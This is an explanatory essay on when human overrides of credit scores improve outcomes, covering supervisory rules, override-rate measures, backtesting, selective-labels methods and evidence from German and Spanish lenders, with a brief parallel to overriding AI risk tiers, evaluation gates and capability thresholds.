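# Do outcomes improve when people override automated risk scores? Evidence from lending and its bearing on AI systems

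## What an override is and how lenders keep track of it

Banks use credit scoring, a statistical method, to predict whether a person or firm will repay a loan. A formula turns facts about the applicant into a score, and the bank lends to applicants whose score is high enough. An override is a recorded decision by bank staff to depart from that rule, either by approving an applicant whose score is too low or by rejecting one whose score is high enough.

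Overriding credit scores is an old practice. Scoring models had been around for more than fifty years when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), its guidance for examiners. Because borrowers later repay or fail to repay, a bank with good records can check whether its staff did better than the formula. People who make decisions about AI systems now face a similar choice when their own judgement conflicts with a rule or a test result, but they have far less history to consult.

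### Scorecards and cut-offs

A scorecard is a formula that turns facts about an applicant into a number that ranks the risk of default. *Scoring and Modeling* explains how modelers build one. It is a chapter in the March 2007 credit card examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, which still posts the manual. Modelers start from past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that turned out good, 1,000 that turned out bad and about 750 rejected applicants. For ordinary borrowers, "bad" usually means something like a payment 90 days late or a debt the bank has written off. The modelers then look for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad, such as existing debt or time with the current employer, and assign points to each possible answer. A new applicant's score is the sum of these points. A high score means low risk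 in every example below, though some models use the opposite scale.

A score only ranks people by risk. To turn it into a default rate, the bank needs a chart of the odds at each score, preferably based on its own past loans. In an example from the OCC's 1997 guidance, a score of 200 corresponds to 60 good accounts for every bad one. If the economy or the pool of applicants changes, the odds at that score may fall to 30 to one, roughly doubling the risk even though the ranking still holds.

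The cut-off is the minimum score for approval under the lender's rule. Managers set it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad loans, so two banks with identical scorecards can reasonably choose different cut-offs. An officer who approves an applicant below the cut-off may think the score misstates that applicant's risk, or she may accept the risk estimate and think the loan is worth making anyway. Repayment records can settle the first kind of disagreement, but settling the second also requires knowing what the bank wanted from the loan.

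### An applicant on each side of the line

Suppose a bank's rule is to reject applicants who score below a cut-off of 200. One applicant scores 185, but a loan officer approves her because she keeps large deposits at the bank, which the scorecard does not count. This is a loosening override, in which a person approves a case that the score would reject. Lenders call it a low-side override because the applicant's score is below the cut-off.

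Another applicant scores 230. The officer declines him after learning that he filed for bankruptcy last week, too recently for his credit report to show it. This is a tightening override, in which a person stops or restricts a case that would pass on its score. Lenders call it a high-side override.

According to the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process*, another chapter of the same manual, high-side overrides generally happen when the lender learns damaging information about an applicant. The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners, lists insufficient income and a recent bankruptcy as typical causes. Often the bank has a separate written rule on these points, and the officer who declines the applicant is applying it. A bank's count of overrides can therefore include many cases in which one rule took precedence over another and the officer used little judgement.

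Manual review is not an override either. The OCC describes automated systems that sort applications into four groups: approve, decline, recommend approval and recommend decline. The two "recommend" groups generally go to a staff member for review, and agreeing with the recommendation is not an override.

Some banks replace the single cut-off with a band, say from 190 to 210, and send everyone inside it to an analyst. In 1997 the OCC found that such banks commonly left the band out of their override statistics, counting only refusals above 210 and approvals below 190. It called the practice inappropriate and recommended treating 210 as the cut-off, so that an approval at 200 counts as a low-side override. Leaving out the band omits decisions on marginal applicants, where the score is least useful and an analyst's judgment might add the most.

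### Decisions, terms and ratings

In the simplest kind of override, staff reverse the formula's decision to approve or deny a loan. They may also keep the decision but change the terms, by granting a larger or smaller loan than the formula suggests or by charging a different interest rate. The OCC's retail handbook lists departures from pricing policy as exceptions to credit policy, separate from score overrides, while an appendix to the OCC's fair lending booklet covers overrides of underwriting and pricing policies together. In what follows, a larger loan or a lower rate than the formula prescribes counts as loosening, and a smaller loan or a higher rate counts as tightening.

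If an officer changes a loan's terms instead of refusing it, the lender can still see whether the borrower repays. But the result is harder to interpret, because the terms can affect repayment. The FDIC warns that a borrower who receives a higher credit line than she can service is more likely to default. If an officer cuts her line and she then pays on time, the officer may have overestimated her risk, or the smaller line may have helped her avoid default.

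In lending to companies, a third kind of override changes the borrower's risk grade. With their supervisor's permission, large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. These banks give each corporate borrower a grade, and each grade has an estimated probability of default. One step on the scale is called a notch. Suppose a model places a manufacturer in the sixth grade, counting from the safest, and an analyst moves it to the seventh because she has just heard that its main customer cancelled a contract. She has tightened by one notch. The company may well keep its loan, but the bank now treats it as riskier.

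The ECB (2026), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, defines this kind of override in the June 2026 version of its guide to internal models as a discretionary intervention that adjusts or replaces an input, an intermediate result or the final rating. This definition excludes a good deal of human judgement. If the model requires an analyst to grade the quality of a firm's management, for instance, her grade is an ordinary input. An automatic downgrade for a payment more than 30 days late is also part of the rating system. Breaches of internal policy are not overrides either, and the bank should document them separately. US supervisors, by contrast, count special rules for certain applications as a type of override. Override rates from a European corporate portfolio and an American card portfolio therefore measure different behaviour and should not be compared directly.

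### Reason codes and override rates

Lenders usually give each override a reason code, a short label for why the person departed from the score. The FDIC distinguishes three types of override. An informational override rests on facts outside the scorecard, such as the deposits of the applicant who scored 185. A policy override follows a special rule for certain kinds of application. An intuitional override rests on judgement alone, which the OCC described in 1997 as "gut feeling".

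The codes don't fit soft information well, though it is an important category. Soft information is knowledge that is hard to record as data, such as an impression from an interview, and an officer could file it as information or as intuition. Because the label depends on the officer whose decision it justifies, a bank that finds its informational overrides have good outcomes should read what staff wrote before drawing conclusions.

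Override rates measure how often staff depart from the score. The OCC recommended a separate rate for each direction in 1997 and repeats the formulas in its 2021 handbook. The low-side rate is the number of approvals below the cut-off divided by all applicants below it. The high-side rate is the number of refusals at or above the cut-off divided by all applicants there. The FDIC adds an overall rate, all overrides divided by all applicants. An invented bank with 1,000 applicants shows how far the three can differ:

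| Score | Applicants | Approved | Declined | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or above | 700 | 665 | 35 | 35 of 700, or 5% (tightening) |
| Below 200 | 300 | 30 | 270 | 30 of 300, or 10% (loosening) |
| All | 1,000 | 695 | 305 | 65 of 1,000, or 6.5% |

There is no official source for the 10% override rate that people in the trade often quote as the most supervisors will tolerate. Compliance Action (1999), a trade publication, answered a reader who had heard that examiners look for discrimination once a lender overrides more than 10% of scores. It called the figure "word on the street", at least about the OCC, and pointed out that the examination procedures did not contain it. It advised starting an internal audit at 5% or less. It did not specify a denominator, and the invented bank above would be at the 10% limit by one measure and well under it by the other two. In its 1997 guidance,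 the OCC told banks to set their own maximum and gave no number, explaining that a reasonable rate depends on the product, how the bank uses the model and how recently it moved from human judgement to scoring.

Whatever the threshold, overrides can lead to discrimination because discretion gives staff room to treat similar people differently. US law forbids lenders to do so on grounds such as race or sex. In 1997 the OCC told its examiners to focus on overrides for this reason. Examiners might compare applicants whom staff had approved despite low scores with applicants from a protected group who had similar scores but were refused.

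### Following the loans afterwards

Override rates measure how often people overrule the score, but not whether they were right to do so. To find that out, a bank has to track the overridden loans separately. The Basel Committee (2022), which sets international banking standards, requires banks that use internal ratings to "identify overrides and separately track their performance". The purpose is a backtest, which compares earlier predictions or decisions with what later happened. A backtest of overrides should show their predictive value, meaning how much the human decision helps predict the outcome beyond what the score already predicts. Whether it does depends on the comparison group, because applicants below a cut-off default more often than those above it, no matter who approves them.

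The FDIC notes that managers often keep the code on an exceptional loan even after the condition that triggered it has gone, and it asks examiners to check whether a bank's practice of dropping or changing codes distorts the comparison. For example, if a bank removes the override label from borrowers whose scores have since recovered, only the weaker borrowers still carry it, and the officers who approved the whole group look worse than they were. Lenders also need to wait before judging an override, since a new borrower's creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent, according to the OCC.

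Even careful records show repayment outcomes only for applicants who were approved, a limitation known as the selective labels problem. If an officer approves the applicant who scored 185, the bank learns whether she repays, but if he declines the applicant who scored 230, there is no loan and so no outcome to record. Modelers have the same problem. They make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved because, as the FDIC observes, lending to people a bank would otherwise reject just to improve a model would cost too much. The OCC also reports that noncomplex community banks generally track only low-side overrides, so they don't count the ones that tighten lending. Lending records are therefore much better evidence about overrides that loosen lending than about those that tighten it.

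### What supervisors ask for

The FDIC's manual is the strictest on overrides. If a scoring system predicts losses well and reflects the risk the bank wants to take, managers should override it "with considerable caution", and a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". That comparison is an exaggeration if taken literally, since the invented bank above still turns away nine in ten applicants below its cut-off. But overrides do weaken a bank's control over risk, because the bank chose its cut-off to produce a certain loss rate and each approval below it adds risk outside that plan. Heavy overriding also makes later tests of the model harder to interpret, because the loans on the books no longer reflect the score alone. Neither point shows that overridden loans do worse than their scores predicted. The FDIC accepts a temporary rise in overrides while staff learn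 to trust a new system, and asks examiners to review the number and types of overrides and any effect on the quality of the bank's loans.

The OCC's retail handbook treats overrides as one class of policy exception and accepts them more readily, since few policies can cover every lending situation. Banks typically cap exceptions by dollar amount or by number per month, report them to senior managers and the board, and review them more closely when volumes reach a set level. Under the handbook, managers may insist on stricter adherence to the policy if loans made as exceptions perform worse than expected, or revise the policy if they perform better. The FDIC says of exceptions in general that having none can be a warning sign, because the policy may be too vague to breach.

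In April 2026 the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance on scoring as part of a wider revision of the rules on model risk. The revised rules do not cover generative or agentic AI models. The formulas for override rates remain in the retail handbook.

European rules go furthest in having banks check whether overrides work. The ECB expects a bank's policy to limit how many notches staff may move a rating up, meaning towards lower risk, and what share of ratings they may override. Banks should be stricter with upward moves than with downward ones. They must record each override and should keep the reasons for it. They should then compare how well ratings separated good borrowers from bad before and after the overrides. They should also look for recurring reasons, which may belong in the model. Too many overrides can signal a weak model. If overrides don't consistently make ratings more accurate, the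 bank should tighten its criteria for them.

These rules reflect a disagreement about what human judgement is for. The Basel Committee holds that scoring models use only part of the available information, that applying them mechanically also causes errors, and that people must therefore consider what the model leaves out. The FDIC's card manual says that well-designed models are usually more reliable than subjective methods. Much of the difference comes from the type of loan. A card issuer has thousands of similar accounts to learn from, while a bank that lends to large companies may have few defaults to study and an analyst who knows each firm. The ECB likewise tells banks to rely more on the statistical model when they have more relevant observations, and it expects overrides to matter less in retail lending.

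### The counterparts in AI

Three kinds of decisions about AI systems are close parallels to lending overrides. A risk tier is a category, assigned to an AI system by rule or questionnaire, that determines which duties apply to it. Putting a system in a lower tier than the rule or questionnaire indicates is loosening. An evaluation-based gate makes a system's release or use depend on test results, and releasing a system that failed the tests is loosening. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer must apply stronger safeguards. Loosening here means not applying them when the evidence required by the developer's own rules indicates that the model has reached the threshold. In each case, tightening is the opposite decision, such as holding back a system that passed its tests.

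## How to tell whether an override was an improvement

An override improves on a rule if the outcome is better than it would have been had staff followed the rule. A bank either lends to an applicant or turns her away, so nobody sees both outcomes. The bank has to estimate the unseen outcome from other applicants, and whether its overrides appear to work depends heavily on how it makes that estimate.

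### When a person can beat a score

A loan officer can do better than a score if she knows something it leaves out, such as last week's bankruptcy filing. She can also do better if the score is wrong. It may be out of date, as in the OCC's example of odds that halve when conditions change, or it may misjudge a particular group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 loans from a US online platform that approves and prices loans with no human involvement. They trained a model on the same inputs because the platform withheld its risk scores. The model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Consistent with this, the platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women, 8.3% on loans to men, and less on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to White, Hispanic or Asian borrowers. An officer who knew of these errors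 could have predicted repayment better than the model, although US law would forbid her to adjust for race or sex.

A score may also predict default correctly and still leave out something the bank wants, such as a long relationship with a customer. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this "omitted payoffs bias". One common omission is the effect of the decision itself. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, not whether intervening would help. Two applicants may have the same score although one would manage a smaller loan and the other would default on a loan of any size. An officer who can tell them apart adds something useful, but a count of defaults at each score won't show that benefit.

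Human judgement also has weaknesses that a formula lacks. The same officer may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, and she may see patterns that don't exist. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, Bishop and Trout describe a 1960s experiment on a test in which psychologists diagnosed patients from their drawings of people. Chapman and Chapman paired 45 drawings with diagnoses at random and showed them to students. The students still reported almost the same links between drawings and disorders that practising clinicians claimed to find in real patients. A loan officer with a theory about which trades or neighbourhoods are risky could make the same mistake, and if her theory is a stereotype, her overrides will be biased as well as inaccurate.

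Incentives can distort decisions even when the officer's predictions are good. An officer paid by the number of loans she makes has a reason to approve bad ones, while one held responsible for every default has a reason to refuse good ones. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, ran an experiment with a South African lender whose officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk. Management told the officers to reverse a rejection whenever a computer flagged it for approval, but they did so only 53% of the time.

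### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. As Grove and Meehl later retold it, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. The researcher should ignore the formula. A "broken leg" has since come to mean a rare but decisive fact that a formula leaves out.

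Meehl nevertheless thought that experts should usually defer to formulas, because formulas kept doing as well or better when researchers compared the two. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, summarises two later reviews of this research. In the first, from 2000, formulas were ahead by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of 136 comparisons, experts were ahead by that much in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close. In the second, from 2006, formulas did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and experts did better in 10%.

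Grove and Meehl applied such results to overrides by reasoning that an expert who is less accurate overall than a formula must be wrong more often than right when the two disagree. When they make the same prediction, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree.

Grove and Meehl also saw that some overrides can be improvements even when overrides as a whole do worse than the formula. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree about 20 people, and the expert is right about 8 of them and the formula about 12. In 5 of these cases she spotted a possible broken leg, a fact the formula didn't consider, and she is right about 4 of those. In the other 15 she weighed the same facts differently, and she is right about only 4 and the formula about 11. If she had overridden the formula only in the first 5 cases, she would have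 been right about 15 of the 20, more than either the expert or the formula alone. Grove and Meehl therefore recommended a high threshold for overriding, but said they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

Two features of the research limit what it shows about lending. First, Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts better from the same data. Recht argues that the formula wins this comparison almost by definition when accuracy is judged on average, because if the future resembles the past, nobody can do better on average than by predicting the most common outcome among past cases with the same recorded facts. A loan officer who overrides a score because of a fact outside the scorecard is using different data, so this argument doesn't apply to her. Second, many of the experts may never have seen the formula's prediction. If so, their disagreements with it were not overrides,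 and they might have deferred to it had they seen it.

Bishop and Trout discuss experiments that come closer to real overrides. People received a formula's predictions and could depart from them, sometimes after being told that the formula was more reliable than experts. They typically saw more exceptions to the formula ("broken legs") than there were, and predicted less accurately than if they had always followed it. Expertise usually made little difference. The studies Bishop and Trout cite date from 1966 to 1984, long before modern credit scoring, so they are better evidence of a general tendency to override too often than of how often loan officers make this mistake.

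Bishop and Trout allow an exception for experts who apply a theory that already predicts well, particularly if it points to a fact the formula doesn't use. In lending, the exception would apply to an analyst who downgrades a manufacturer because its main customer has cancelled a contract, since lost sales make debt harder to repay. An officer who overrides a score because they dislike an applicant's manner has no such theory. Even the analyst's advantage may be temporary, because modelers can often add a useful fact to the next version of the formula.

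### A worked backtest

A backtest has to compare the number of defaults among loans approved by override with the number the score predicted. Being right more often than wrong is too low a standard for a lender. If applicants below the cut-off have a 15% risk of default, an officer who approved them at random would be right 85% of the time and could still lose the bank money.

Suppose officers approve 40 applicants below the cut-off, each with a predicted default rate of 15%. The score predicts 6 defaults, and only 3 occur. If the prediction was correct and the officers had no insight, the probability of exactly *k* defaults would be

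C(40, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(40 − *k*),

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* borrowers from 40. Adding the probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 defaults gives about 13%. Officers with no insight at all would thus do this well about one time in eight. It would take 2 defaults or fewer to bring the probability below 5%, a common standard for ruling out chance. The calculation also assumes that borrowers default independently of one another. In a recession many default together, which makes chance results more extreme than the formula implies.

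Even if the result isn't luck, the scorecard may have overestimated these applicants' risk, rather than the officers having chosen well. The bank rejects most people below its cut-off, so it has little data on how often they default. If everyone with those scores has a 7.5% risk, 40 of them picked at random would also produce 3 defaults on average. In that case, the bank should correct its scorecard, and it has no reason to give officers more discretion. To distinguish the two explanations, it needs to know how often applicants with the same scores default when officers haven't selected them.

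Whether the loans made money is a separate matter. If a repaid loan earns 80 and a default costs 600, the bank breaks even when 80 × (1 − *p*) = 600 × *p*, where *p* is the default rate. This gives *p* = 80/680, or 11.8%. The 40 loans, 3 of which defaulted, earned 37 × 80 − 3 × 600 = 1,160. If 6 had defaulted, as predicted, the bank would have lost 880.

The table adds two invented groups of 40 loans with the same earnings and losses.

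| Predicted default rate | Defaults expected | Defaults observed | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 3 | 1,160 |
| 10% | 4 | 4 | 480 |
| 20% | 8 | 5 | −200 |

In the group with a predicted rate of 10%, the officers added no predictive value, since defaults matched the prediction exactly. Their overrides were profitable only because the bank's cut-off was so strict that it turned away applicants well below the break-even default rate. The bank could have earned the same by lowering the cut-off. In the group with a predicted rate of 20%, unless the result was luck, the officers picked borrowers who were safer than their scores implied, but not safe enough to make the loans profitable. A bank that looked only at profit would therefore rate the first group's officers above the second's, even though only the second's may have had real insight.

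Comparing average default rates can also mislead. Two loan officers might both approve anyone whose true risk is below 10%, but one works in a town where most applicants have a risk of 2%, and the other works in a town where many have a risk of 9%. The second will see a higher default rate even though both officers are equally skilled and apply the same standard. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because the average includes people far from the margin where the decision was close. Coots and colleagues avoided it in their audit by comparing profits. They reasoned that a lender who prices risk accurately should earn similar returns from every group. That reasoning works less well for a lender that demands extra return on risky loans, so they also checked the platform's profit targets.

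### Accuracy before and after overrides

When an analyst changes a company's risk grade and the loan stays in place, the bank can see whether the borrower repays and compare the two grades against that outcome. The ECB expects this before-and-after comparison, and a common measure for it is the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier rating than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many banks report the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus 1.

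If a model puts one company in each grade from 1 (safest) to 7, and the companies in grades 4 and 7 default, then pairing each defaulter with each of the five companies that repaid gives ten pairs. The company in grade 7 was rated riskier than all five, and the one in grade 4 was rated riskier than three. The model therefore ranked 8 of the 10 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.80 and a Gini of 0.60. If an analyst had moved the company in grade 4 to grade 6 before it defaulted, the AUC would have risen to 0.95 and the Gini to 0.90. If she had instead moved the company in grade 7 to grade 5, the AUC would have fallen to 0.65 and the Gini to 0.30.

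The AUC measures only how well grades rank companies by risk. An analyst who moved every company one notch towards higher risk would leave the AUC unchanged, even if the new grades greatly overstated the chance of default. A bank therefore also needs to compare predicted and actual default rates, as in the backtest above.

The measure is less reliable for decisions to approve or refuse, because the bank can calculate it only for loans it made. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that accepted applicants are those the model rated least risky, so testing a scorecard on them alone makes it look better than it would on all applicants. Overrides can have the opposite effect. If officers approve only the most promising people below the cut-off, the low scorers who receive loans will repay unusually well, and the score will seem worse at ranking risk than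 it is.

### Why refusals almost never get a grade

Lenders eventually learn the outcome of almost every loosening override, because the loan is made, but of almost no tightening overrides, because the applicant is refused. This is the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that wanted to improve its small loans with machine learning. Repayment records could not show whether the model was right to favour applicants whom loan officers had refused.

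A bank might estimate how refused applicants would have repaid by looking at approved applicants who look similar on paper. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and repayment. Statisticians then call the outcomes "missing at random", meaning that among applicants with the same recorded facts, those refused would have been no more likely to default than those approved. Informational overrides break this assumption. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject applicants because of a court judgment that the scorecard leaves out. Most approved applicants with similar scores have no such judgment, so their good repayment record is a poor guide to how the refused applicants would have repaid.

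Using the score to estimate whether the refused applicants would have repaid is no better. The score puts these applicants above the cut-off, so the bank would count most of the refusals as mistakes by assumption. If the bank trusted the officers' reasons instead, it would count every refusal as a success.

Some outcomes are also missing because applicants decline loan offers. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that applicants probably use private information when deciding whether to accept an offer. Someone who expects to repay easily may find a cheaper loan elsewhere, so the borrowers who remain may be riskier than their applications suggest.

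The gap also keeps staff from learning. Bishop and Trout describe a senior philosopher who helps hire junior colleagues and, seeing how good they are, becomes confident in his interviewing skill. He never finds out how the candidates he rejected would have done. Similarly, a loan officer who refuses too many people hears about the loans that went bad but not about the good borrowers she turned away, so she has little reason to become less strict.

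### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the bank would otherwise refuse. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such data the "acid test" for methods that guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, but notes that it is very costly to obtain. In the worked example, lending to 40 random applicants with a 15% default rate would cost the bank 880 on average. Testing tightening overrides this way should cost less, because the refused applicants scored above the cut-off and should be profitable on average if the score is right. Kozodoi and colleagues used a random sample from a small-loan business to check methods for correcting scorecards. Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants improved the scorecards only modestly. Their method for estimating a scorecard's accuracy on all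 applicants was more useful, raising profit by about 8% when they used it to decide how many applicants to accept.

Karlan and Zinman tested random approval in South Africa with a lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Officers sorted rejected applicants into hopeless cases and marginal ones just below the lender's standard. They were then told to approve some of the marginal applicants, chosen at random by a computer. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*, 787 applicants took part. The extra loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary loans. This suggests that the lender had been refusing people worth lending to.

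The lender's prices help explain how this was possible with a default rate of about 20% among new borrowers. It charged 11.75% a month on the original balance for four months, or 47 for every 100 lent. Even if defaulters repaid nothing, a lender with no other costs would break even at a default rate of 47/147, about 32%.

Random approval gives a reliable answer only if staff follow the instructions. Officers approved just 53% of the applicants they were told to approve, so human judgement still influenced who received a loan. To deal with this, Karlan and Zinman's study of borrowers' welfare compared everyone assigned to approval with everyone assigned to rejection, whatever the officers then did. But repayment records exist only for loans that officers made, so the profit results cover only applicants who had passed a second look from the officer, and none of those whom officers had put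 in the hopeless group.

A lender can test overrides without deliberately making risky loans by comparing officers who differ in leniency. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls its version of this method contraction. Suppose a bank assigns applicants at random to two officers, and the lenient one approves 90 of every 100 while the strict one approves 80. The bank takes the records of the lenient officer's 90 borrowers and removes the 10 with the lowest scores. If 4 of the remaining 80 defaulted, compared with 6 of the strict officer's 80, the score was a better basis for the extra refusals than the strict officer's judgement.

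Contraction requires that applicants be assigned to officers at random, because otherwise the strict officer may have had riskier applicants. It also works only where officers disagree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that methods for correcting this sort of bias commonly assume every case had some chance of approval. But if every officer refuses people with a recent bankruptcy, the bank's records cannot show whether those refusals were right. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* extends the approach by working out when differences between decision-makers are enough to determine a prediction rule's error rate exactly, and how narrow a range they give when they are not.

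A bank can also randomise whether officers see the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed this design and tried it on bail decisions. It can show whether people decide better with a score than without one, even though nobody knows the outcomes of refused applicants. Suppose a bank has two random groups of 1,000 applicants:

| | Without the score | With the score |
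|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 720 |
| Approved and defaulted | 50 | 46 |
| Approved and repaid | 650 | 674 |

An officer makes an error by approving someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid. The bank doesn't know how many people in each group would have repaid, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both. The officers with the score approved 24 more people who repaid, so they refused about 24 fewer who would have. They also approved 4 fewer people who defaulted, so they made about 28 fewer errors. This count treats all errors equally, but the bank can give defaults more weight. The method assumes that seeing the score affects repayment only by changing the officer's decision. That assumption would fail if officers told applicants their scores and the applicants then behaved differently.

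The design doesn't settle whether officers with a score do better than the score alone, because we still don't know the outcomes of people above the cut-off whom officers refused. The data can only give a best case and a worst case, known as bounds. D'Amour shows that with one group of officers, the distance between the bounds grows in proportion to the share of applicants refused despite scoring above the cut-off. Using both groups in the experiment can narrow the bounds.

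These bounds can be wide. The bank in the override-rate example approved 30 people below its cut-off and refused 35 above it. If 3 of the 30 defaulted, those loosening overrides gained the bank 360, because it earned 80 on each of the 27 repaid loans and lost 600 on each default. Refusing the 35 cost the bank 2,800 if all of them would have repaid, and saved it 21,000 if all would have defaulted. The combined effect of the overrides was therefore somewhere between a loss of 2,440 and a gain of 21,360.

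Further assumptions narrow the range, but the bank has to defend them. Suppose the score predicts a 4% default rate for the 35, and the bank assumes that their true rate was between 4% and 20%. The average effect of the refusals then lies between a loss of 1,848 and a gain of 1,960, so the bank still can't tell whether they helped. They paid off only if at least 5 of the 35 would have defaulted, which is more than three times the predicted rate. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* develops formal methods for evaluating algorithms when decision-makers act on unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only bounds in that situation. It gets exact answers by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case had some chance of approval.

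### How many loans it takes

Even with complete outcomes, a bank needs many loans to tell good overrides from lucky ones. Suppose it wants to distinguish a 5% default rate in one group from a 10% rate in another. By the usual standards, it wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of loans needed in each group is approximately

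(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²,

which comes to about 430. The 1.96 reflects the false-alarm standard and the 0.84 the chance of detection. If the rates were 5% and 7.5%, the bank would need nearly 1,500 loans in each group.

The invented bank makes 30 loosening overrides for every 1,000 applicants, so it would need more than 14,000 applicants to collect 430 overrides, and then up to two years to see how the loans perform. Testing each reason code separately would require 430 loans per code. Comparing overridden loans with a fixed prediction requires fewer loans, provided the prediction is reliable. About 150 would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 7.5% from a predicted 15%, but that is still nearly four times the 40 in the worked backtest.

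## Bank records: how overridden loans turned out

Several lenders have given researchers records of tens of thousands of loans or more, enough to detect fairly small differences in repayment. In the studies below, researchers analyzed decisions that loan officers had already made, so each result depends on which loans they compared and what they assumed about loans that were never made.

### German savings banks

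In *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions*, Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012) analysed more than a million loan applications from customers of German savings banks, with data on which applications the banks accepted and how those loans performed. Officers often used their discretion, especially for existing customers and applicants of medium credit quality. In a preliminary 2010 draft, which covered 2004 to 2008, overrides made up more than 16% of all acceptances. The researchers found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans.

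How well this reflects on the officers depends on which loans the overridden ones are compared with. If the overridden loans only did as well as others with the same score, the officers' judgement added nothing to the prediction. But if they did as well as loans with better scores, the officers seem to have picked borrowers who were safer than their scores indicated.

Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) review this research in *Hardening Soft Information*. They say an earlier version of the German study compared overrides with otherwise similar loans that scored above the cut-off. By their account, the overridden borrowers repaid just as well despite having worse scores, which is evidence of skill.

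It may not have taken much skill. If most of these applicants scored just below the cut-off, their predicted risk was barely higher than that of people just above it. This is plausible because lenders used discretion mostly on applicants of medium quality. The scorecard may also have overestimated risk below the cut-off.

Some of what the officers knew was hard information that a bank could add to its scorecard. They relied mainly on hard facts, such as heavy use of a credit line, when customers had a credit history, and used soft information mainly for those without one, such as young people. In a separate study of more than a million German loans, *What do a million observations have to say about loan defaults?*, the same researchers (Puri, Rocholl and Steffen, 2017) recommend that a bank have a new customer open a simple savings or checking account and watch it for a while before deciding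 on a loan. Loans made this way default less often because the bank can use the account's history. An officer who vouches for a long-standing customer may be relying partly on the same kind of history.

### Spanish lenders before and after the 2008 crisis

Officers at a group of Spanish lenders overrode far more freely, and with worse results. In *Gender and Credit Risk*, Reynal-Querol and Montalvo (2020) studied about 380,000 mortgage and consumer loan applications that the lenders' branches decided between 2000 and 2012. The officer saw both a risk score and a recommendation based on the bank's credit policies, and the two could conflict. For example, a mortgage for more than 90% of a property's value could have a good score but a negative recommendation.

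The bank told officers to refuse loans with a negative recommendation unless the case was exceptional, and to explain any exception. From 2002 to 2008, officers approved about 80% of the loans with a negative recommendation. The FDIC warns that heavy overriding amounts to having no cut-off, and that was nearly true at this bank.

At a given risk score, loans that officers approved against the recommendation became delinquent (more than 90 days late on a payment) more often than loans on which they followed it. This shows that the recommendation contained useful information about risk, and that whatever the officers knew did not make up for ignoring it. The result doesn't prove that the officers chose badly among the applicants they were supposed to refuse. The recommendation reflected policies that the score did not fully capture, so those applicants may have been riskier than their scores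 implied, whoever approved them. Judging the officers' choices would require knowing how the refused fifth would have repaid.

Comparing male and female officers gives a better idea of how the extra overrides affected delinquency. Women made up 22% of the 1,507 officers. They received applications with almost the same scores and recommendations as men did, and approved almost the same share of those with a favourable recommendation. But men's approval rate for applications with a negative recommendation was 13 percentage points higher. At the same risk score, loans approved by women had a delinquency rate about 15% lower. Reynal-Querol and Montalvo attribute the gap to women following the recommendations more often.

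As a rough check, the published averages imply that men approved about 96 of every 100 applications and women about 92, and that around 12.4% of the loans men made and 10.7% of those women made became delinquent. For every 100 applications, men therefore made about 11.9 loans that became delinquent and women about 9.8. If the rest of their lending was equally good, about two of the men's four extra loans became delinquent, a rate of roughly 50%, compared with 12% for all loans. That rate is so high that overriding may not explain the whole gap, and men may also have differed from women in other ways, such as where they worked.

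The gap did not appear under the scoring models in use after 2009, when the bank changed how it managed credit risk. That fits the authors' explanation if branches then had less freedom to overrule the system. The authors also found that female loan officers with many bad loans were more likely to suffer career setbacks than men with the same record. If so, officers' willingness to override depended partly on how a mistake would affect them personally, as well as on what they knew about the borrower.

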